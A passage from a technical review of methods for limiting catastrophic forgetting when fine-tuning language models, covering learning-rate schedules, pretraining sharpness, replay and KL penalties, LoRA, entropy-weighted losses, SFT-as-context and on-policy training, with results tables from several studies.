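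At the higher rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, TALR raised the average score on the general tests from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the medical score from 55.8% to 54.2%. At 10⁻⁶, it raised the general score from 69.2% to 71.7% but lowered the medical score by 3.3 points. Reducing the learning rate was much more effective than reweighting, since ordinary SFT at 10⁻⁶ scored 19 points higher on the general tests than TALR at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and less than one point lower on the medical task. TALR makes most sense when a developer needs a high rate and the hard tokens are not the main thing the model has to learn.

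### Longer pretraining can make forgetting worse

How much a given learning rate damages a model also depends on the model's pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. The base model kept improving with more pretraining. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a science test. It did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may appear only later in larger models, if at all.

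Checkpoints from a single pretraining run differ in their learning rates as well as in how much text they have seen. To separate these effects, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models (15 to 90 million weights) on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first the gains from extra pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity, but beyond a certain point more pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse overall.

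Choosing the best SFT learning rate for each of six new tasks and each amount of pretraining helped only in some cases. On four of the tasks, extra pretraining still eventually made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting ordinary web text. Smaller steps can make up for the greater sensitivity if the best rate for the new task falls quickly as pretraining gets longer, but not if that rate stays about the same.

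Rofin and colleagues trace the growing sensitivity to sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. In a sharp region, a small change to the weights can raise the loss much more than in a flat one. Because the learning rate η is limited to 2/λ, a model can't settle where the sharpness λ is above 2/η, which is 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 20,000 at 0.0001. Experiments on simpler networks found that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η. Most developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in a sharper region. For language models trained with Adam, the formula is only a rough guide.

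Measuring the curvature, or sharpness, of a large model directly takes too much computing, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding a little noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B are useful test cases because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. In both models, estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and then rose steeply as the learning rate fell. From that point in pretraining, SmolLM3 also forgot much more when fine-tuned.

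The timing suggests that the falling learning rate caused the change, but a direct test did not confirm it. Rofin and colleagues continued the pretraining of SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once with a constant rate and once with a falling one, and sharpness followed a similar path in both runs. They suspect that the runs were too short or that a change of training data disturbed them. The falling rate is also probably not the only cause, because Springer and colleagues' small models all finished at a rate of zero, yet those with longer pretraining were more sensitive.

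### Tests of flatter pretraining

Better evidence comes from pretraining whole models with different schedules. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared a constant learning rate with six schedules that lowered it, using models with 1 and 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned every model on Tülu 3 data, searching for the best SFT rate for each. The constant-rate models had a higher loss than the others before SFT, but afterward they had the highest average score on three tests of knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. They beat the next-best schedule by 0.3 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger.

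The gains are small, but they appeared again when the researchers added a mid-training stage and when they pretrained the smaller model on 2 trillion tokens. Lowering the learning rate made the smaller models about two to three times as sharp, measured by the sum of the curvature in all directions. Sharper models tended to score lower after SFT, with a correlation of −0.71, although the comparison covered few schedules.

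Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured forgetting directly, as the rise in loss on pretraining text. For a small change Δ to the weights,

forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of that movement. Doubling the distance makes forgetting four times as large, while doubling the curvature only doubles it. The formula leaves out the slope of the pretraining loss because the slope is close to zero by the end of pretraining.

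Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to lower κ. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours regions where nearby weights also have a low loss, but it roughly doubles the computation per step.

Watts and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 60 million weights on code, after either ordinary pretraining or pretraining with SAM. When both versions reached the same loss on the code, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by about 0.1 with SAM, which is the 80% reduction reported in the paper's summary. SAM still reduced forgetting when the base models had equal pretraining losses, so it did not help merely by slowing pretraining down. Higher peak learning rates in pretraining and a shorter final decay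 also reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model slightly worse.

In a larger test, Watts and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B with SAM only during a mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens. Compared with ordinary mid-training, this reduced forgetting by 31% after SFT on MetaMath, a mathematics dataset, and by 35% after SFT on Tülu 3 data. It brought no improvement after SFT on a music dataset.

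The formula is a rough guide. It usually predicted more forgetting than the researchers observed, and the error grew with the SFT learning rate. It is more useful for explaining why sharp models are fragile than for predicting how much a particular run will forget. Someone who only does SFT can't change how the base model was made, but some developers publish checkpoints from before the final decay. It is worth fine-tuning one of these as well as the finished base model and comparing the results.

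### A learning rate that follows the loss

Since most of the drift happens early, a developer could use a low rate at the start of SFT and raise it later. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derive a schedule of this kind, called FINCH, from a limit on how much a single step can raise the loss on old tasks. The argument has three parts:

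1. The rise in loss can be no larger than the biggest change the step makes to the log-probability of any old example.
2. For a small step of plain gradient descent, that change is at most a constant times the learning rate times the length of the gradient.
3. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the target, and a standard inequality limits that gap to a multiple of the square root of the loss.

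Together with a smaller term for the curvature, this gives

rise in old-task loss ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. At the same learning rate, a batch with a loss of 4 can cause up to twice as much forgetting as a batch with a loss of 1, going by the first term. To keep that term constant, FINCH sets

η = min(η_base / √L, η_max)

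with L averaged over recent batches to avoid sudden jumps. If η_base is 10⁻⁵, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ at a loss of 4, 10⁻⁵ at a loss of 1 and 2 × 10⁻⁵ at a loss of 0.25. Prashant and colleagues capped it at 5 × 10⁻⁵, which in this example takes effect once the loss falls below 0.04. Hard tokens keep their full share of the loss within each batch, unlike in TALR.

The second part of the argument doesn't carry over directly to Adam, which is commonly used to train language models, because Adam's steps barely depend on the size of the gradient. Prashant and colleagues used AdamW in their experiments and acknowledge this gap, so the case for FINCH depends mainly on its experimental results.

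They tested it on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3 8B with three kinds of data that the models knew little about: instructions in Galician, chemistry questions and facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows the results for the invented authors. The columns for general tests give the average change, in points, on four benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and instruction following.

| Method | Qwen3: new facts, % | Qwen3: general tests | Llama 3: new facts, % | Llama 3: general tests |
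|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| SFT at a low rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | 63.3 | −4.8 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Over all six combinations of model and task, the average changes added up to a loss of 61.9 points for ordinary SFT and 3.9 for FINCH. The reported 93% average reduction in forgetting comes from these totals. Gains on one benchmark can cancel losses on another in this calculation, so the models may have lost more of their earlier abilities than the totals show. FINCH also preserved some abilities better than others. After Qwen3 learned the invented facts, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 2.6 points with FINCH and 13.9 with ordinary SFT, but the calibration of its stated confidence got clearly worse with both.

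Prashant and colleagues object to Lin and colleagues' advice because a model trained at a uniformly low rate learns too little. In their test with invented authors, the low rate produced less than half the improvement of ordinary SFT on Qwen3. The two groups' results probably differ partly because of the data. The medical responses consist mostly of tokens to which the models already assigned high probability, while nothing in pretraining would help a model predict the details of an invented author's life.

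The length of training may matter too. A low rate needs more steps to reach the same loss, and Rofin and colleagues' low-rate models reached it because their training continued until they overfitted. A fair test would train the low-rate model until its training loss matches that of the high-rate run, then compare the two models on the new task and on general abilities.

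## Replay, penalties and restricted updates

A low learning rate limits how far training moves a model, but it doesn't specify which behaviour to keep. Replay does so by mixing earlier or self-generated text into fine-tuning, so that the model practises its old behaviour along with the new task. The loss then has two parts:

L = L_new + λL_replay

L_new is the ordinary SFT loss on the new examples, L_replay is a loss on the replay text, and λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, compared two forms of the replay loss. At each position t in the replay text, they are

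next-token form: −log p_new(yₜ)

KL form: Σᵥ p_old(v) log [p_old(v) / p_new(v)]

where yₜ is the token that comes next in the text, v runs over the whole vocabulary, and p_old comes from a frozen copy of the starting model. The next-token form trains the model to predict the replay text, as in pretraining. The KL form trains it to give the same probabilities as the frozen copy, whatever the next token is.

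Suppose the starting model gives "the" a probability of 0.7 and "a" a probability of 0.3 at some position. When fine-tuning begins, the new model is identical to the starting model, so the KL form has no gradient. The next-token form does, and it pushes the score of "a" up with a strength of 0.7 if the next token is "a", or down with a strength of 0.3 if the next token is "the". In text sampled from the starting model, "a" appears 30% of the time, so the average push is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. If "a" appears half the time in text from another source, the average push is 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2, and the model drifts towards that source's wording.

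On self-generated text, the two forms have the same gradient on average, but the next-token form is noisier because it uses one sampled token at each position.

### Text the model writes itself

Pretraining data is the obvious source of replay text, but most developers don't publish theirs. Text sampled from the model can be used instead, because it resembles the text the model was trained on. Marek and colleagues first tried this on a model with 2 million weights, which learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1000, one task after another. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When a frozen copy of the model generated replay examples of the earlier tasks before each new one, the model no longer forgot them.

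They then pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, with λ set to 10. The KL form led to the least forgetting, and it worked about equally well with real pretraining text and self-generated text. The next-token form was only slightly worse.

In tests on a model with 6 million weights, replay also made higher learning rates usable by preventing most of the forgetting they normally cause. Reaching a given loss at a tenth of the rate took about ten times as many steps, so the steps saved by training at a high rate could offset the extra computation for replay. These results may not carry over to large models.

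The largest test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. Getting replay text from an assistant is harder, because its training usually excludes user turns from the loss, so it may not write realistic prompts. Marek and colleagues gave the model only the beginning-of-sequence token, and it produced text much like pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

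Ordinary SFT on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware, made the model better at Verilog but worse at three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Replay in the KL form prevented almost all of this loss, both with self-generated text and with pretraining data from OLMo 3, used in place of Llama's unpublished data.

Next-token replay on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that it forced the model to learn a second new kind of text on top of Verilog, as in the example with "the" and "a". The KL form only compares the two models on the text, so the text doesn't have to match the original data closely. The three tests don't cover repetition loops or loss of variety, so replay may not have prevented those.

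### Models with little spare capacity

Replay stops working when a model lacks the capacity to store both the old and the new material. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which is 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million weights. They pretrained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could not reach a low loss on English and Spanish at the same time, so λ only determined which language it did worse on. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English.

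In a wider set of runs, every model could reach a target loss on Spanish under a weak penalty, but forgetting was severe. Under a strong penalty, small or heavily pretrained models failed to reach the target within 100 epochs. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, although replay affected forgetting more than size did.

This is another possible reason, besides sharpness, why long pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. Marek and colleagues did not measure how much information each model had stored, so they can't fully separate the two explanations. The question matters for small models built to be cheap to run, because some developers pretrain them on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. If no value of λ lets such a model learn the new task and keep its old abilities, switching to a larger model may help more than further tuning.

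### Replay and a penalty with LoRA

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, combined next-token replay on public web text with a different KL penalty:

L_SFT + β KL(new ‖ old)

The formula applies the penalty to the new task's prompts, where the developer wants the model to change, so a large penalty weight β blocks learning as well as forgetting.

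The experiments used LoRA adapters to fine-tune four Qwen 2.5 assistants with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Each run used 1,000 examples of one task, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. The table shows averages over the models and five tasks. The general score covers six benchmarks, and the score on the new task measures how closely answers match a reference answer in meaning.

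| Replay texts per new example | β | General score, points lost | New task, points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Without protection, fine-tuning on a thousand examples lowered the largest model's score by 20.9 points, to slightly below the smallest model's original score. Adding one replay text per example with β = 0.001 prevented about four fifths of the average drop without reducing the gain on the new task. Raising β to 0.01 prevented the entire drop but reduced that gain by about 40%.

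Replaying one text per training example doubles the computation, and replaying three quadruples it. The penalty requires running the original model on the same text, which adds 50% to the computation of full fine-tuning by Riemer and colleagues' count. With full fine-tuning, the penalty also requires keeping a second copy of the weights in memory. LoRA doesn't need the second copy, because switching off the adapter restores the original model.

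These results differ from the Verilog test in two ways. First, next-token replay on substitute text helped, perhaps because plain LoRA did so much damage that pulling the model towards ordinary web text was an improvement, even if that text didn't match Qwen's pretraining data. Second, Riemer and colleagues found that text the models wrote themselves was too uniform to make a meaningful difference. Marek and colleagues' method of starting from a single token may produce more varied text. Developers who plan to use self-generated replay should read a few hundred samples before training on them.

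### Replaying answers to old prompts

Developers who fine-tune a model on several tasks in turn often still have the prompts from earlier tasks. The simplest form of replay reuses these prompts with their original answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, replaced the original answers with the model's own. After each task, the model answers old prompts, a scoring program keeps the best answers, and the developer adds them to the next task's data for ordinary SFT. Because the model already gives these answers a high probability, they produce only small gradients unless the model starts to drift.

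The method was tested on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news, using full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The usual measure of forgetting here is backward transfer, the average change in a task's score between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence. For Qwen2.5 7B, backward transfer was −13.9 points without replay. With replay equal to 1% of the new data, it was −4.3 using the original answers and −2.3 using the model's own. At 10%, the figures were −1.4 and −0.7.

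The quality of the answers matters as well as their source. When Chen and colleagues kept the model's worst answers instead of its best, backward transfer at 10% replay fell to −3.5, worse than with the original answers. They also tried scoring answers by the model's own confidence, which needs no reference answers. This worked about as well on average but did worse on a set of arithmetic problems where the model was confidently wrong.

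The published figures need checking. With confidence scoring, Qwen3 8B scores exactly 2.58 points higher than Qwen2.5 7B on each of the eight tasks, which is very unlikely for two different models. The overall accuracy given for ordinary replay on Qwen2.5 is 62.6%, but the eight task scores average 65.5%. Calculated from the task scores, the new method's advantage in final accuracy falls from 2.9 points to 0.6. The idea is plausible and easy to try, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

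### How much old text to replay

A small, fixed set of texts can help even over a long series of tasks. *GeRe* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 15 classification and question-answering tasks in sequence, mixing the same 1,000 randomly chosen web texts into every task.

They also tested a penalty on the model's internal activations. For each activation in the last layer, they computed the mean and standard deviation over the replay texts, then classed each value as high, low or neutral, with cut-offs one standard deviation above and below the mean. The penalty applies only when training moves a value out of its original class. The table shows final scores in per cent. Before training, the model scored 66.5% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge.

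| Method | Full fine-tuning: MMLU | Full fine-tuning: 15 tasks | LoRA: MMLU | LoRA: 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 38.3 | 37.5 | 55.8 | 73.4 |
| Next-token replay | 50.5 | 39.3 | 58.7 | 75.5 |
| Replay and KL penalty | 51.0 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 74.8 |
| Replay and activation penalty | 55.4 | 70.3 | 65.3 | 75.1 |

With full fine-tuning, replay alone recovered 12 points on MMLU but did little for the 15 tasks. The activation penalty made a large difference on those tasks. Some of the drop in task performance probably came from the model failing to use knowledge it still had. Scores on two tasks dropped after the model trained on a third with an unusual instruction format, then recovered when later tasks returned to the normal format.

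A general assistant has many more abilities to preserve. About 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the Jais 3 SFT mixture, are replay. That share is a reasonable starting point for a similar project, but only runs with smaller shares could show how little replay would be enough.

### Whether LoRA forgets less

Since LoRA freezes the original weights, many developers expect it to protect old abilities. Biderman and colleagues stated the usual view in the title of their 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Zhang and colleagues' results support the claim that LoRA forgets less. Without replay, LoRA lost 10.7 points on MMLU and full fine-tuning lost 28.2, even though LoRA used a higher learning rate (10⁻⁴ compared with 3 × 10⁻⁶). However, their adapters were unusually small, changing only two of the attention matrices in each layer and having 0.042% as many weights as the full model.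 LoRA also trained for only 8 epochs per task, compared with 15 for full fine-tuning.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, also found that LoRA forgets less, and they located most of the forgetting that remains. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

in which each term responds to one direction in the input, vᵢ, and produces one direction in the output, uᵢ, with a strength of σᵢ. Matrices trained with LoRA contained strong new directions that had no counterpart in the original model, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning did not produce them. Reducing the strengths of these directions after training made the model clearly better at predicting pretraining text and barely affected the new task, which is good evidence that they cause forgetting. They accumulate when a developer trains LoRA on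 one task after another, and LoRA models tended to do worse in that setting.

Marek and colleagues got the opposite result with their 205-million-weight model, where LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for every method, which is low for LoRA. The low rate would explain why LoRA learned less but doesn't easily explain the extra forgetting. The average loss of 15.4 points that Riemer and colleagues reported also came from training adapters, which had less than 0.5% as many weights as the model, but the researchers did not run full fine-tuning for comparison.

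LoRA freezes the original weights, but this alone does little to prevent forgetting, because the adapters still change the output of every matrix they are attached to. In practice, LoRA often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but how much less depends on the learning rate, where the adapters are placed and how long training lasts.

### Less weight for confident conflicts

Replay adds text to the training data. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), from Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, instead reduces the influence of certain tokens in the new data. It relies on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities:

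H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and ln 20, or about 3.0, when 20 tokens are equally likely. A token in the training data can have a low probability either because the model is unsure or because it strongly expects something else. Diao and colleagues call the second case a confident conflict. These tokens are often names, rare terms or errors in the data. In a first experiment, the researchers left out the loss on tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, and this nearly eliminated forgetting on their tests.

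Leaving tokens out means losing what they could teach, so EAFT multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

L = −Σₜ (Hₜ / ln 20) log p(yₜ)

To save computation, it calculates Hₜ from only the 20 most likely tokens. In the earlier translation example, the model gave "petit" a probability of 0.1 and "chien" 0.9. The entropy is 0.33, so "petit" gets a weight of 0.11. If the model had instead given "petit" and nine other words a probability of 0.1 each, the entropy would have been 2.30 and the weight 0.77. TALR would treat the two cases alike because it uses only the probability of the right token.

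Diao and colleagues trained three assistants on 19,000 mathematics solutions at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The general score averages results on tests of knowledge, following precise instructions and interpreting Chinese pronouns.

| Model | Mathematics before, % | Mathematics after SFT | Mathematics after EAFT | General change, SFT | General change, EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
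| GLM4 9B | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | −6.0 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | −3.2 | −1.1 |

EAFT lowered the mathematics score by at most a point and prevented between a third and four fifths of the loss of general abilities. It adds almost no computation and needs no old data or second model. TALR protected general abilities no better than ordinary SFT on two of the three models. A KL penalty with β = 0.5 cut the loss of general abilities to 1.5 points on Qwen3, but on the largest model it limited the mathematics score to 53.6% and still left a general loss of 3.9 points.

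The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, a lower learning rate, which Lin and colleagues found very effective on similar models. All the runs also lasted ten epochs, far more than most developers would use, so ordinary SFT may have caused more forgetting than necessary. EAFT is the wrong choice for correcting a model. If the model assigns high probability to an outdated fact, the corrected fact is a confident conflict, and EAFT will give it little weight.

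### Letting the original model write the final answer

A developer who already has a damaged model can sometimes get around the damage without training it again. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested 19 pairs of models, each an assistant and a version of it fine-tuned for mathematics, code or estimating the nutrients in a meal. Fine-tuning had lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points. Much of this came from two measures for the nutrition models, which fell by about 75 points each. The other nine fell by an average of about 24 points. Several of the measures test format or the language of the reply, so part of the loss may be in how the models answer.

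In this method, called SFT-as-context, the fine-tuned model first answers the request. The original model then writes the final reply after receiving the request, that answer and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The table shows some of the average scores, in per cent.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned model | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
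| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Precise instructions, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Questions in a conversation, coding models | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Reply in the user's language, nutrition models | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

Across all the tests, the method kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94% of the lost general ability. It can also combine the two models' abilities in one reply. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, 30.7% of its replies were both correct and properly formatted, compared with 27.2% for always picking the better of the two models' separate replies. The second step alone does not explain the gains, because giving the original nutrition models their own first answers as context left their estimates about as inaccurate as before.

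This requires extra computation for every request. For mathematics and code, the second reply adds at most 13% to the number of tokens the fine-tuned model writes. The increase is much larger when compared with using the original model alone. On one reading test, the fine-tuned coding models wrote an average of 10,799 tokens before the original model gave an 8-token answer. On the main nutrition test, the second reply was about twice as long as the first. The developer must also keep both models running, and the user has to wait for both replies.

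The original model also relies too readily on harmful answers. When Tang and colleagues generated the first answer with models that others had deliberately stripped of their safety behaviour, attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 17% for the original models and 71% for the stripped ones. The fine-tuned model itself remains damaged, so any further training starts from the damaged version.

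### What each method needs

The results in this table come from different models and tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Old data | Extra computation | Second model | What it saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL replay (Marek and colleagues) | Self-generated or substitute text | Sampling the text, then replay batches during training | Frozen starting model during training | Almost all of the loss on three knowledge tests |
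| Web-text replay and KL penalty with LoRA (Riemer and colleagues) | Public web text | At least double | None, since the adapter can be switched off | General loss cut from 15.4 to 2.8 points |
| On-policy replay (Chen and colleagues) | Prompts from earlier tasks | One round of answers after each task | None | Loss on earlier tasks cut from 13.9 to 2.3 points, in figures that need checking |
| Fixed replay and activation penalty (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,000 web texts | 1,000 extra texts per task | Starting model, once, to record activations | MMLU loss cut from 28.2 to 11.1 points with full fine-tuning, and from 10.7 to 1.2 with LoRA |
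| LoRA alone | None | None, and less memory | None | MMLU loss of 10.7 points instead of 28.2 in one study, more forgetting than full fine-tuning in another |
| EAFT (Diao and colleagues) | None | Almost none | None | General loss cut by 2.1 to 3.6 points |
| SFT-as-context (Tang and colleagues) | None | A second reply to every request | Original model, permanently | 94% of the general loss, with 92% of the new gains kept |

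## Training on the model's own answers, and choosing a run

Replay trains a model on its old behaviour, but the model still learns the new task from answers it didn't write. Several research groups have argued that those answers are the main cause of forgetting. Such off-policy data can push a model towards wording it would almost never produce, while on-policy training reinforces good answers the model already gives.

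Diao and colleagues found a matching difference between individual tokens. The model had either given the tokens in its own sampled answers a high probability or been unsure what should come next. SFT data also contained many of the confident conflicts that EAFT gives less weight.

However, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found that much of the forgetting in the best-known comparisons disappears when SFT uses a lower learning rate and smaller batches. A developer therefore has to decide whether to put effort into on-policy training or into choosing better SFT settings.

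### Distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 3B, a small assistant. They trained dozens of models with different settings to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use tools. For reinforcement learning they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. They rewarded only correct answers and did not penalise the model for moving away from its starting point.

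They plotted each model's score on the new task against its average score on six general benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the new task while the general scores barely changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing general ability, and the difference was largest in mathematics.

To explain this, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. The best one was the KL divergence between the old and new models, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

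mean over x of KL(π_old(· | x) ‖ π_new(· | x))

They studied it most closely in a small image network, where they could run hundreds of experiments. They first trained the network to recognise items of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. Changes in the weights or activations explained at most 58%. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

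Reinforcement learning tends to produce a small divergence because a task often has many correct solutions, some closer to the starting model than others. Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.3, another correct answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6 in total. If we sample from the model and keep only the correct answers, the two answers appear 75% and 25% of the time. A new model with these probabilities has a divergence from the old one of

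KL(new ‖ old) = 0.75 log (0.75 / 0.3) + 0.25 log (0.25 / 0.1) = 0.92

If a demonstrator always gives the second answer, a model that copies it is just as accurate, but its divergence is log (1 / 0.1) = 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that filtering the model's own answers in this way gives the closest distribution that is always correct. They also proved that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest solution the model can represent, under assumptions that real neural networks meet only approximately. The proofs use KL in the opposite direction from the predictor, but in the small network that direction worked almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

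Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT by making wrong answers less likely. To find out which difference matters, the researchers used four methods to train models on the chemistry questions.

| Method | Source of the answers | Also trains on wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model being trained | Yes | Little |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model being trained | No | Little |
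| SimPO | Outside sources | Yes | Much more |
| SFT | Outside sources | No | Much more |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled at every step. 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT, so where the answers came from mattered more than whether training used wrong ones.

Training can also reach a nearby solution without on-policy sampling. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the correct labels closest to the starting network's predictions, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched the results of reinforcement learning. The model's final distance from its starting point therefore seems to matter more than whether it generated its own training data.

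### New answers in every epoch

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two approaches on four Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion weights. The new tasks were IFEval, which tests following precise instructions; MMLU, which tests broad knowledge; and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The SFT answers came from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. The table shows the gain on each new task and the average drop on other tasks, in points. A negative drop means the average on other tasks rose.

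| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

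GRPO forgot far less in every case. Removing its KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. The Countdown comparison is the least fair to SFT, because Joshi and colleagues found that the published SFT answers for that task contain no reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also tested how recent the model's own answers need to be to limit forgetting. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model still caused a lot of forgetting. When they sampled new answers at the start of each epoch, two Qwen models matched or beat the new-task accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Sampling once per epoch is more efficient than sampling at every step, so it is a practical compromise for tasks whose answers a program can check.

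The poor result for answers sampled once is hard to reconcile with the argument about distance. By that argument, correct answers from the starting model should cause very little forgetting, because they are samples from the nearest perfect solution. The result may be poor because the training set had at most five answers per prompt, and a high learning rate can push a model well past the distribution those answers came from. Chen and colleagues trained their smaller models at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. In one comparison, lowering it to 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but the model still scored lower on the new task even after ten epochs.

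Their measurements also weaken the case for KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting. The correlation between the two was 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. Training Llama 3.2 1B on its own MMLU answers produced a smaller divergence than training it on the larger model's answers (39.3 compared with 48.4) but a larger drop on other tasks (34.6 points compared with 28.9). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six runs for each model and task. A small divergence on new prompts is also little evidence of a small divergence on very different old ones. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), a KL penalty on the new task can prevent forgetting only if the new data is close enough to the old data.

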